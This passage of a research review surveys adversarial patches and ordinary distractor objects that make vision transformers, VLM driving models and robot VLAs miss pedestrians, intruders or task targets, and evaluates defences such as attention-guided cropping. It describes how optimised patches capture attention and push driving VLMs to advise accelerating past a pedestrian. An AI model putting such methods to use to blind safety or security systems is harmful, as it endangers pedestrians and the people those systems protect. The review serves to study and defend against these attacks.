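*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie et al., 2022) showed that a patch can produce such a dominant token. In the trained transformers the researchers examined, queries tended to cluster some distance from the keys, so moving a key towards the queries raises its score with nearly all of them. The researchers optimised patches to have this effect, using full access to each model's internals.

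Their experiment with DETR, a transformer-based object detector, is the closest to the proposed attack. They put a patch near the top left corner of 100 COCO photographs, where it covered less than 0.64% of the picture, and optimised it to make the detector treat objects as background. They left out boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so occlusion explains little of the result. The table gives mean average precision for four versions of DETR:

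| Version of DETR | No patch | Patch optimised on the output | Patch also optimised on attention | Same patch, one token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 51.9 |
| R50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 52.9 |
| R101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 48.9 |
| R101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 56.6 |

The two kinds of patch had the same size and position, so only their content can explain the difference in their effects. For R101, patches optimised against the output alone caused a serious loss of performance, and those optimised against attention as well caused an almost complete loss.

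The last column is the best evidence that captured attention caused the missed objects. Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the one token that the patch was meant to promote, out of at least 625, with the same token from the clean picture, and this restored most of the lost accuracy. When the patch had been optimised on the output alone, the same replacement recovered at most about four points, so those patches lowered accuracy in some other way.

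Optimising a patch to capture attention made less difference for some of the image classifiers tested. For ViT-B, a patch covering 0.5% of the picture cut accuracy from 85.0% to 3.1% without the attention objective and to 0.1% with it. For a high-resolution version of DeiT-B, accuracy fell from 82.0% to about 40% either way. Accuracy also fell from 80.6% to 49.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network that has no attention mechanism.

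Size mattered for these patches too. Halving the width of the ViT-B patch left the model with 50.1% accuracy instead of 0.1%.

### Steering attention in vision-language models

Researchers have since applied the same idea to VLMs. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) tried to protect privacy by hiding a chosen region of a photograph from a VLM but not from people. Their software alters the digital image so that the image encoder gives the region little attention. It also shrinks the region's value vectors, so any remaining attention carries less information. The software needs access to the encoder but not to the language model.

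The researchers took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and asked the models whether the object in the chosen region of each was in the picture. The models detected all of these objects before the software altered the photographs. Afterwards, LLaVA detected 1.7% of them, BLIP2-T5 6.1% and Instruct-BLIP 10.5%. The paper's claim of a reduction of up to 98% comes from the LLaVA result. The software stopped altering a picture once the object went undetected, so the detection rates might be higher with differently worded questions.

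The researchers asked about each object by name, so these were failures to find it, which is worse than leaving it out of a description. The hidden regions covered 62% to 63% of the picture on average, so filling most of the frame didn't guarantee that an object would influence the answer.

However, the changes affected the whole image, including the object being hidden. An attacker who can only put something next to an intruder can't make such changes.

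The main cause differed between models. With LLaVA, lowering attention alone left 7.0% of objects detected, while shrinking the values alone left 58.3%. With Instruct-BLIP, lowering attention alone left 28.6% detected, while shrinking the values alone left 10.6%, about as few as doing both.

*Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes images altered so that image tokens outweigh the words of the query, which lets an attacker get the same chosen response to different questions. The optimisation uses the model's internal attention weights. The method isn't designed to hide an object, but it could weaken the protection in the example above, where the person's token scored 5 because the task asked for a person. Asking for the target may not help if the image tokens outweigh the question.

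Similar methods exist for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises a patch so that the parts of the instruction that matter for the movement direct their extra attention to it instead of the relevant objects. The attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) needed only the parameters of a VLA's encoders. In simulation, its optimised patch drew attention away from the task's objects, whereas a patch of random noise left attention largely stable. This comparison is useful because the noise was just as irrelevant to the task and also altered part of the view.

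### A pedestrian next to an advertisement

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real scene in which a VLM overlooks someone. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached a crossing while a pedestrian walked across. A patch filled the advertising panel of a roadside bus shelter. When the car was 10 m from the crossing, the patch took up about 5% to 7% of the width of the camera's view. The researchers could query the models and read their answers, but the attack did not use access to the models' parameters.

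Three VLMs built for driving described the scene as the car approached. The share of frames in which they mentioned a pedestrian, based on a search for words such as "pedestrian" and "person", fell from 92.3% to 21.2% for Dolphins, from 89.7% to 34.8% for OmniDrive and from 94.6% to 48.2% for LeapVAD.

This is roughly the outcome the warning predicts, but a plain advertisement might not have caused it. The researchers had optimised the patch to make the model answer that the road was clear and the driver should accelerate. The patch may have removed the pedestrian from the descriptions by pushing the model towards that answer, rather than by drawing attention away from her. Fernandez and colleagues attribute some of the differences between models to how each connects vision and language, but they didn't measure attention. They also don't report a test with an ordinary poster of the same size,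 which would have shown how much of the effect depended on the pattern.

Mentioning the pedestrian didn't always lead to safe advice. LeapVAD recommended accelerating in 68.4% of frames and mentioned a pedestrian in 48.2%. If both figures cover the same frames, it must have done both in at least 16.6% of them.

Larger targets seem to have been harder to hide. In a motorway scene, a patch on a billboard reduced mentions of a concrete barrier by 33 to 41 percentage points, compared with 46 to 71 for the pedestrian, even though the billboard patch was bigger. However, the researchers optimised the billboard patch to make the car turn, not to hide the barrier, so target size may not explain the difference.

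### Access to the model and the step to print

An attacker doesn't always need access to the target model, because patches optimised on other models can transfer to it. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) optimised patches on substitute models and inserted them into 992 photographs taken from cars. The patches were meant to make a VLM report something false, such as a stop sign that wasn't there. They succeeded in 40.3% of cases with GPT-4o and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4, though newer models have since replaced both. These results provide little evidence about whether patches can hide a real object.

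The patch that works best in digital images may not work best once printed. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested patches on a car's roof and patches laid around the car, which left it uncovered, against a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars from above. In digital images, the patches around the car worked best, lowering the detector's objectness score, its confidence that an object is present, by an average of 85.51%. When the patches were printed and photographed outdoors, the roof patch worked better, which Woo and Lee attribute to its being more consistently visible.

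| Study | Where the researchers tested the pattern | Access to the tested model | Where the pattern was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kolter | Digital photographs; printed, with a webcam | Full | Anywhere in the picture |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Digital photographs | Full | Mostly in a corner |
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | Digital photographs | Image encoder | Across the whole picture |
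| Xu and colleagues | Robot simulation | Encoders | Within the camera's view |
| Guo and colleagues | Digital photographs | None; optimised on substitutes | On plausible surfaces in the scene |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Driving simulation | Answers to queries | On a roadside panel or billboard |
| Woo and Lee | Digital images; printed, outdoors | Full | On or around the car |

Only two of these studies used printed patterns, and both attacked YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. None of the results for VLMs involved a physical object in front of a camera.

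### What carries over to ordinary objects

These experiments show that an irrelevant pattern can capture a model's attention and make it miss targets elsewhere in the picture, but they don't show that size alone is enough. Content made a large difference between patterns of the same size: the attention objective reduced DETR's performance to almost nothing, an effective patch impaired YOLOv3 much more than DPatch did, and random noise barely shifted a robot model's attention. A blank billboard is probably more like the noise than the optimised patches, but none of these experiments tested one.

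Size still helped patterns that already worked. Lovisotto and colleagues got stronger effects from larger patches, as did Lee and Kolter in their webcam demonstration. An ordinary object might also happen to produce high-scoring tokens, and enlarging it could then do real harm. An attacker could look for such objects by testing many, without designing a pattern. None of these studies reports how often ordinary objects get high scores.

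High attention might not be enough to distract a model. In the CSS study, objects with higher raw attention weights tended to have less influence on the description. A billboard could receive a large share of the weight in some layers without changing the model's answer.

The token replacement in the DETR experiment suggests a way to test how an ordinary board makes a detector or VLM miss a person. Researchers could look for scenes in which adding a board makes the model stop reporting a person. Before the tokens enter the transformer, they could replace the board's tokens with those from the same scene without the board, while keeping the person's tokens from the scene with it. If the model reports the person again, the board was interfering through its own tokens. If it doesn't, the board had probably already changed the person's tokens in an earlier part of the model.

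## Tests with cars and robots

Pasting an elephant into a photograph alters a single image, whereas a car or robot uses a stream of images, often from several cameras, to decide how to move. Tests with moving machines are therefore closer to a real attack, although most still take place in simulators. They also introduce new causes of failure. For example, an object on a table can make a robot fail at its task without misleading its vision, because the arm can knock into the object.

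### Laser returns and flashing lights

Many self-driving cars carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Each reflection becomes a point, and software looks for cars and people in the resulting cloud of points. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a team that included researchers from the University of Michigan and Baidu optimised the shape of objects so that this software would miss them, then 3D-printed the objects and tested them with lidar-equipped cars. The software missed the optimised object itself rather than being distracted by it from something else.

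Zhu and colleagues examined attacks with ordinary objects in a 2021 conference paper, *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, which is cited in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles. The question in the title is close to the one the Santa Barbara warning raises, but it concerns a different sensor. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) summarises research showing that attacks with objects exploit the geometry and physics of lidar and have caused missed objects, false detections and unstable tracking. An object affects lidar through the points its surfaces send back, regardless of how much of a camera picture it fills, so lidar experiments can't show whether a camera-based model gives large objects too much weight.

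Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), from Ben-Gurion University, the University of California, Irvine, and Fujitsu, investigated a physical weakness of cameras after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. For *PaniCar*, they filmed a white Honda Civic through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 for 30 seconds. The Honda's blue and red emergency lights were off for the first 15 seconds and flashing for the last 15. They then ran four object detectors on every frame.

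With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's score dropped from 0.98 to 0.03. A system with a detection threshold of 0.5 would have detected the car in some frames and missed it in others. Adding software that tracks objects from frame to frame did not solve the problem.

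Feldman and colleagues trace the effect to flare, which is stray light from a bright source that scatters inside a lens. Flare changes the brightness of the picture around the source, and the detectors performed worse mainly in the dark, which fits this explanation. The damage therefore happens in the lens, before a model processes any objects in the picture. The lights were also mounted on the car that the detectors had to find, so the experiment had no separate distractor. The researchers warn that someone might use flashing lights to hide other things nearby, but they mainly measured detection of the car with the lights.

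The study also can't explain the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had Tesla's camera but not its detection software, and they note that investigators had identified distracted drivers as a primary cause.

### Irrelevant objects beside a simulated road

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) directly tested whether irrelevant objects disturb a car, using 100 pairs of short routes built in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, and differ only in one deliberate change. In one group of pairs, the change should make no difference to a driver. Examples are a construction site in a neighbouring lane, a crowd on the pavement, an object that the car could pass without leaving its lane, and a picture of a child or of a red light on a bus stop or an advertisement.

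They scored each model by the harmonic mean of its driving score and success rate, which is low if either number is low. The table shows the results on routes with irrelevant objects and the change from the paired routes without them.

| Model | What it receives | Score with irrelevant objects | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 93.7 | −2.2% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 86.8 | −5.9% |
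| PlanT 2.0 | Object data from the simulator | 82.9 | −13.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 82.3 | +4.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 66.3 | −4.7% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 66.0 | −8.4% |
| TCP | One camera | 42.8 | +3.6% |

SimLingo and Orion, the two models built on language models, lost 5.9% and 8.4%. PlanT 2.0 lost the most. It receives each object's position directly from the simulator instead of camera images, so an object's size in the image can't explain its mistakes. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe it swerving to avoid a single mailbox on the centre line, which it could have passed safely. They think the mailbox's position resembled that of the traffic cones that mark construction sites in CARLA.

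The reported errors were overreactions. SimLingo and PlanT drove about 10% slower on average when irrelevant objects were present, and SimLingo slowed for construction work in the next lane as if it were about to change lanes. Needless braking or swerving can cause an accident, which might be enough for an attacker. But these systems reacted to harmless objects, whereas the warning is about systems failing to notice things.

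Results from other routes give more reason to doubt that an object's size determines how these models respond. In one set, unfamiliar obstacles blocked the car's lane, and the four best models scored only between 11 and 23, even when the obstacles were large and plainly visible. In another, a wall stood across the whole road, usually with a life-sized photograph of a road printed on it, and the same four models fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to the road in the photograph and reported a car that was part of the picture. The cars had to react to these obstacles, so neither test measures distraction, but both show that an object can fill much of the view without triggering the right response if it looks unlike the obstacles in the training data.

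*Fail2Drive* contains one scene that resembles the warning about pedestrians, in which someone crosses the road as a car passes a construction site. The paired route has the construction site without the pedestrian, so comparing the two can't show whether the site distracts the car. That test would need a route with the pedestrian but no site, and a model that can cope with pedestrians. On routes where people walked along the road ahead, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases, and its text output often described a car or cyclist that didn't exist.

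Fernandez and colleagues put an optimised patch on a bus shelter, and VLMs stopped mentioning a pedestrian in most frames. The pictures on bus stops in *Fail2Drive* were not optimised, and the group of tests that includes them caused only small losses. That fits the idea that the optimised pattern caused most of the effect in the earlier experiment. However, the two studies used different models and measures, and the losses in *Fail2Drive* are averages over several kinds of irrelevant object. The child appeared at two sizes, but Gerstenecker and colleagues don't report separate results for each size.

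Ordinary advertising can also mislead a VLM by its appearance. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) shows a model mistaking an advertising board at a bus stop for a street sign indicating a traffic signal. This is a single example, and the model misidentified the board rather than overlooking a real object.

A few tests have used physical VLM-driven vehicles instead of simulated ones. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove two small vehicles around a purpose-built track and attached optimised patches to a stop sign and to another vehicle. Both test vehicles then drove wrongly. Printed patterns can therefore disturb a VLM through a real camera, at least when they are optimised to do so. However, the vehicles completed only 72% of their runs even without a patch.

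### Extra objects on a robot's table

Far more data on ordinary distractors comes from robots than from cars. The usual test gives a VLA an instruction such as "put the spoon on the towel" and adds unrelated objects to the table.

In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest such test, with five VLAs and 6,000 simulated scenes. They randomly chose between one and twelve objects from a set of 61 and placed them at random on the tabletop. They left out any object that would have made the instruction ambiguous, kept a minimum distance between the target and its neighbours, and discarded scenes in which more than half of the target was hidden. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

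| Model | Original scenes | With added objects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 58.7 | 24.0 | 34.7 |
| OpenVLA | 53.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| CogACT | 74.3 | 48.0 | 26.3 |
| π0 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 24.1 |
| Octo | 17.3 | 11.7 | 5.6 |

OpenVLA and Octo did only some of the tasks, so their rows aren't directly comparable with the others. The losses are much larger than those in *Fail2Drive* and larger than almost all of those on the visual questions, probably in part because the robots failed for several reasons at once.

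The robots often picked up the wrong object, such as a screwdriver instead of the spoon, or a blue box-shaped tin of meat instead of a green can of 7UP. Collisions were also common, with CogACT touching a distractor in 87% of scenes and π0 in 84%. The researchers counted a task as completed even if the arm had hit something. When they counted only collision-free successes, the rates for the three models that did every task fell to between 8% and 10%. A human operator with perfect eyesight might also do worse if they had to steer a clumsy arm through a crowd of mugs and boxes.

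Occlusion also accounts for some of the drop in success. Success fell steeply as the added objects began to hide the target, until they covered about a fifth of it. Rasouli and colleagues also list successes with and without occlusion, but these figures seem to be shares of all trials, because for nearly every model they add up to the overall success rate. They therefore don't measure how often a robot succeeded when the target was fully visible, which is what matters most for the attack.

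Performance fell as the researchers added distractors, then stayed roughly level beyond five. Rasouli and colleagues mention size as one of the properties that make a scene cluttered, but they report results only by the number of objects, occlusion and an overall measure of clutter, not by size. The clutter measure combines variation in colour, contrast and orientation over the whole scene, so a single large, plain box might hardly raise it.

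The three models that attempted every task often failed in different scenes. Together they completed about 67% of the tasks, although none completed more than 48% alone. An arrangement of objects that makes one model fail may not affect another, which would make an attack harder for someone who doesn't know which model is in use.

The researchers repeated the test with a real arm, running π0 on 216 scenes with up to 16 distractors. Success again fell as clutter increased, and the robot sometimes reached for the wrong object even when there was only one distractor. The model had learned each skill from 42 demonstrations without distractors. Adding 45 demonstrations with distractors for each skill raised its success rate from 47% to 65%, so at least some of the weakness came from the lack of distractors in the original training.

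### Similarity, position and habit

The robot benchmark *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) counted the distractors close to the target. With five or more, every model succeeded less than half as often as with none. Nearly all of this decline came from robots approaching or grasping the wrong object, which suggests a problem with perception. However, the task involves partly hidden targets, so occlusion may have made robots more likely to choose the wrong object.

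Copies of the target do harm because they look like it. In *LENS* (2026), the robot had to move one particular bowl, identified by where it stood. Adding more bowls cut the success rate of the model π0.5 from 85% to 50%. Removing the extra objects from the robot's view raised it to 69%, so what the robot saw caused at least part of the loss. But an extra bowl is a poor model of an irrelevant object such as a billboard, because only the wording of the instruction makes it the wrong bowl.

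*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports the largest drop in performance. Every model completed at least 80% of its tasks when the target was alone. With up to seven distractors around the target, the existing models completed less than 10%. The distractors came from a set of eight objects that the robots had seen in training. Because the robots had learned to pick up each of these objects, a distractor was another possible target, much like a conflicting distractor in the Idis pictures.

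*LIBERO-Plus* seems to contradict these results. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) added confounding objects to simulated tables and found that the success rates of five VLAs fell only slightly. Performance dropped sharply when they moved the target instead, and they conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target would be. One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well on one set of tasks without the instruction. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the original task.

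A robot that reaches for a remembered spot is hard to distract, but only because it barely uses what it sees. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) supports this reading. It tests three VLAs and three world-action models, which also predict how the scene will change. The researchers hid between a quarter and all of the target from the cameras at various stages of the task. On average, the six models succeeded in 81% to 93% of trials, 4 to 12 percentage points below normal. Adding distractors lowered success more, by 26 to 32 points.

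The distractors in *LIBERO-VPro* shared the target's category, colour, shape or use, stood where the target normally stood, or blocked the arm's usual path. The models coped well with objects that merely looked similar, but failed when the distractor disrupted the familiar layout. Putting a rival object in the target's usual place also means moving the target, which *LIBERO-Plus* found harmful by itself, so the rival object may not be the only cause of those failures. A few trials with a real arm showed broadly the same pattern.

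These habits limit how far the robot results apply to a camera at a fence. An intruder has no usual place for the system to memorise, so the small losses in *LIBERO-Plus* don't show that the camera would cope with distractors. The large losses in *LIBERO-VPro* may come from a habit that a security camera couldn't have formed.

### A carrot and a knife

*Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) reports a small test that meets more of the attack's conditions. A real robot did simple tasks with and without one added object, which in several tasks looked nothing like the target. The table shows the percentage of successful trials without and then with the added object. A plus sign marks versions of the models that the researchers had tried to improve.

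| Task | Added object | OpenVLA | OpenVLA+ | π0 | π0+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the carrot | Knife | 32 → 20 | 60 → 48 | 16 → 12 | 40 → 36 |
| Pick up the knife | Carrot | 36 → 12 | 64 → 36 | 24 → 8 | 40 → 28 |
| Put the carrot on the plate | Knife | 4 → 8 | 16 → 12 | 12 → 8 | 36 → 36 |
| Put the carrot on the plate | Cloth | 4 → 4 | 16 → 8 | 12 → 4 | 36 → 32 |

Averaged over the four models, the carrot lowered the success rate for picking up the knife from 41% to 21%. The knife had a smaller effect on picking up the carrot (37% to 29%) and almost none on putting the carrot on the plate. Every figure for an individual model is a multiple of 4, which suggests 25 trials for each, so a difference of 4 points may reflect a single trial. The carrot's effect is worth taking seriously because it is large and appears in all four models.

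Here an ordinary object that looked nothing like the target often made a robot with a real camera fail. The table doesn't show how the robot failed. It may have reached for the carrot, which was the target in other tasks, or missed its grip on the knife. The researchers also didn't vary the carrot's size. A carrot is bulkier than a knife and usually brighter, so size or salience could explain why it caused more failures, but the knife may also have been harder to recognise and grasp because it is thin.

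*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes robots' grasping errors to salience. When the researchers replaced a red apple with a red block, robots often grasped the block, although π0.5 correctly left it alone in 85% of trials. The researchers say that on cluttered tables the robots resorted to "blind grasping", taking hold of any salient object within reach. The first result doesn't show distraction, because the apple had been removed. The second is closer to distraction, but objects within reach differ in position and familiarity as well as salience.

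To separate such causes, *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) sorts distractors into three kinds. Some look like the target and are related to it in meaning, some are the same type of object with different physical properties, and some are arbitrary objects that don't resemble it. Each condition has 200 simulated trials, with the same random starting points for every method compared. Adding a large and a small version of each arbitrary object would make it possible to test the effect of size.

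*DTP* (2026) measured how much attention three VLAs gave to parts of the picture that were irrelevant to the task. All three gave these regions more attention in failed attempts than in successful ones (p < 0.001), especially while the robot was grasping and handling the target. The distraction may not have caused the failures, however. A robot that has already missed its grip ends up in unusual positions, with the target out of place, and this might shift the model's attention to irrelevant regions. Some scenes may also be harder for other reasons, and cause both the failure and the stray attention.

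### Coloured circles and safety judgements

A VLM that controls a household robot should refuse to switch on a microwave with a knife inside. In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) tested whether simple marks can change such decisions. They drew coloured circles on digital images and asked VLMs to check for danger before planning a task. They used 67 scenes from MSSBench-Embodied and 60 from their own collection, also called SAVeS. Each scene has a safe and an unsafe version, and both come with the same instruction.

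In this attack, software puts a white circle over the object that matters to the task and red circles over unrelated things in the background. The table shows the percentages before and after the attack.

| Model and scenes | Unsafe tasks refused | Real hazard identified | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench | 34.3 → 83.6 | 10.4 → 0.0 | 14.9 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MSSBench | 31.3 → 92.4 | 6.0 → 7.6 | 16.4 → 94.0 |
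| Qwen3-VL-32B, SAVeS | 78.3 → 98.3 | 63.3 → 53.3 | 21.7 → 96.7 |

The circles made the models refuse nearly everything, safe or not. In a security system, this would cause constant false alarms, and the guards might switch it off. The middle column shows an effect closer to blinding. The smaller model identified the real hazard in seven unsafe scenes before the attack and in none afterwards. The larger one lost six on the SAVeS scenes but gained slightly on MSSBench. Some of the loss could come from the white circle, which marks the hazard itself and so isn't a distractor in the sense of the warning.

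Much of the circles' effect depended on their colour. When Hinojosa and colleagues circled the same regions in different colours, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 73.1% of unsafe tasks with red circles and 41.8% with white ones. They attribute this to the association of red with danger, but red may also stand out more in these scenes. Changing the prompt gives better evidence that the colour's meaning matters, because the circles remain equally conspicuous. With red circles in both cases, refusals fell from 73.1% to 46.3% when the prompt no longer mentioned the colour.

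Another of their comparisons bears on whether the surroundings distract a model or the target is just too small. Qwen3-VL-8B identified the real hazard in 10.4% of the unsafe MSSBench scenes when it was given the full picture, 13.4% when the researchers masked the background, and 34.3% when they showed it only a crop of the relevant region. Masking and cropping both remove competing objects, but a crop can also enlarge what is left. If distraction had been the main problem, masking should have helped about as much as cropping, so resolution seems to have mattered more in these scenes. The comparison isn't perfect, since a mask may remove clues that a crop keeps, and a blanked-out picture may be unfamiliar to a model.

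### Security cameras and medical images

None of these experiments used surveillance footage, although the warning is about security systems. The robots' errors don't carry over directly to such systems, because a robot arm can pick up only one thing at a time and so has to choose between a carrot and a knife. This makes the robot more like a VLM limited to one sentence than a detector that can list everything it finds.

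For medical images, the closest evidence still comes from the experiments with the radiologists' gorilla and Shin's star, but neither measured whether the inserted object made the viewer miss something else in the image. Hospitals probably already have suitable images, because many patients have pacemakers or other implants that show up clearly on a scan but are often irrelevant to what the doctor is looking for. But patients with implants differ from other patients in age and health, so a fair comparison would need the same scan with and without the implant, or at least patients matched for the disease.

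## Defences that direct the model to the target

The easiest defence to apply is to tell the model what to look at. To reduce errors on the Idis pictures, Bae and colleagues told their four reasoning VLMs to identify the main object first and to reason only from its visual attributes. The prompt also warned them not to assume that the most visually dominant object was the main one. Accuracy rose for every model, but only by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

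They also tried a shorter prompt on Waterbirds, where the background can suggest the wrong kind of bird. In it, they told the models to reason from the foreground bird's attributes. The table shows accuracy without the prompt, then with it.

| Model | Matching background | Misleading background | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 93.6 → 94.1 | 76.4 → 78.2 | 88.3 → 89.2 |
| Intern-S1-mini | 93.2 → 92.4 | 56.7 → 58.7 | 81.9 → 82.0 |
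| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 94.4 → 92.9 | 80.7 → 84.7 | 90.1 → 90.4 |
| R1-OneVision-7B-RL | 93.9 → 93.9 | 63.0 → 66.3 | 84.4 → 85.4 |

The prompt raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.0 points on images with misleading backgrounds, but by only 0.1 to 1.0 points overall. Two models became less accurate when the background matched, probably because they stopped using it as a clue. With the prompt, Intern-S1-mini was still 34 points less accurate on misleading backgrounds than on matching ones.

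Both prompts also omitted the original request to "use a thinking process", and on Waterbirds three of the four models then wrote shorter traces. Answers with shorter traces tended to be more accurate throughout the study, so some of the gain may have come from the shorter traces.

Bae and colleagues describe the prompt as a sanity check on their explanation that models go wrong when they write too much about the distractor. The models did mention distractors less often with the prompt. In a more direct test, they let a model finish its trace, then blocked the final answer from attending to the words about the distractor. Accuracy rose, and it fell when they blocked the words about the target instead. This suggests that the trace influences the answer rather than merely justifying it. But the blocked words could include class names such as "vehicle", so the intervention may sometimes have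 hidden a conclusion the model had already written down.

A prompt like this only works if its author knows what the target is. Every Idis photograph has one clear subject, and every Waterbirds picture has a bird. But a yard at night may contain only a board, which is then the main object. The operator can name the target instead ("look for people"), but a model with a narrow instruction may leave out things it would otherwise report, just as Shin's models left out the star when counting ribs. A prompt about people might not help the model report an unattended bag or a fire.

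### How a model's attention can choose a crop

Cropping changes what the model sees. The software finds a promising region, enlarges it, and gives it to the model together with the full picture. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, use the model's own attention to choose the region, without retraining the model. One version of their method works like this:

1. The model receives the picture and the question. The software records how much attention the start of the answer gives to each part of the picture.
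2. The software repeats this with the instruction "Write a general description of the image." It divides the first attention map by the second, part by part. The result is the relative attention.
3. It slides windows of several sizes over this map and finds the position with the highest total for each size. It then picks the window whose total differs most from the totals at neighbouring positions.
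4. It cuts out that window, resizes it to the model's input size, and adds the crop's tokens to those of the full picture.

To measure how much a good crop could help, the researchers first cropped around the known location of the answer. They used TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. An answer counted as small if its box covered less than 0.5% of the picture and as large if it covered at least 5%. The table shows accuracy without the crop, then with it.

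| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

All five models gained far more on small targets than on large ones. With crops chosen by relative attention, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA as a whole, and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V\*, a test of small details in high-resolution photographs. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture. It is the closest of these tests to a security system's task of detecting whether anyone is there, and accuracy on it rose only from 85.3% to 87.3%.

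On a graphics card, finding the crop took an extra 1.2 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.3 seconds for InstructBLIP, about as long as generating five to seven words or word fragments of the answer. On an ordinary processor, it took LLaVA-1.5 more than 14 seconds.

### Enlargement or less background

A crop makes the target bigger and removes most of what surrounds it. For the proposed attack, it matters which effect helps, because only removing the surroundings would directly counter a distractor.

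In *HiDe*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of small targets and background interference on V\*, using Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Enlarging the whole picture gave no stable gain, even when the target became as large as it would have been in a crop. Hiding more of the background at a fixed resolution steadily improved accuracy. They conclude that the main problem is background interference rather than small targets.

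This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the errors to size. The reason may be that LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which destroys small details, whereas Qwen2.5-VL can accept pictures near their original resolution. The enlargement test also has a flaw. Liu and colleagues found that surplus tokens lower accuracy by themselves, so the background tokens added by enlarging the whole picture could have cancelled out a benefit from the larger target.

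If background interference causes many errors in current models, cropping out the board could be an effective defence, provided the crop still includes the intruder.

### When the distractor chooses the crop

If the board attracts the attention that selects the crop, the defence directs the model to the board instead of the target. Dividing the attention for the question by the attention for a general description offers some protection, because an object that attracts attention whatever the question should score close to 1. But the software then adds up the scores in each window, which gives large objects an advantage again.

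Suppose two windows contain 36 tokens each. In the first, three tokens show a man at a fence and score 5 each because the question is about a person. The other 33 score 1 each, so the total is 48. The board fills the second window. If its tokens score 1 each, the total is 36 and the software picks the man. If the question raises their scores to 1.5 each, the total is 54 and the software picks the board. These scores are invented, but a picture of a person on the board could plausibly raise its tokens' scores this way.

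Cropping to the wrong region can also make the distraction worse. In LLaVA-1.5, the crop supplies as many tokens as the full picture. If the crop contains only the board, the board's share of the image tokens rises from 2% to 51%, while the man's share halves. The model still receives the full picture, so it might still detect him.

Zhang and colleagues found that models usually gave the correct region more relative attention than an average region of the same size, even when they answered wrongly. That is encouraging, but the target's region has to receive more than every other candidate, not just more than the average. The attention map can also be unreliable. According to *ConFoThinking* (2026), attention varies a good deal between layers and can become diffuse when the question is long. *LookWise* (2026) reports that the map often merges neighbouring objects of the same kind.

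Methods that select a single region can fail when a question involves several objects. Zhang and colleagues' method picks only one region, so if a question concerned both an intruder and a board, it might select only one of them. When Liu and colleagues applied this method to InternVL3, accuracy on V\* questions about single objects rose from 81.7% to 88.7%, but accuracy on questions about the relative positions of objects fell from 78.9% to 75.0%. Liu and colleagues' own method, HiDe, makes a separate attention map for each meaningful word in the question, then arranges all the selected regions in a smaller picture that preserves their layout, so it could keep both the intruder and the board. HiDe scored 92.2% on the single-object questions and 90.8% on the relative-position questions.

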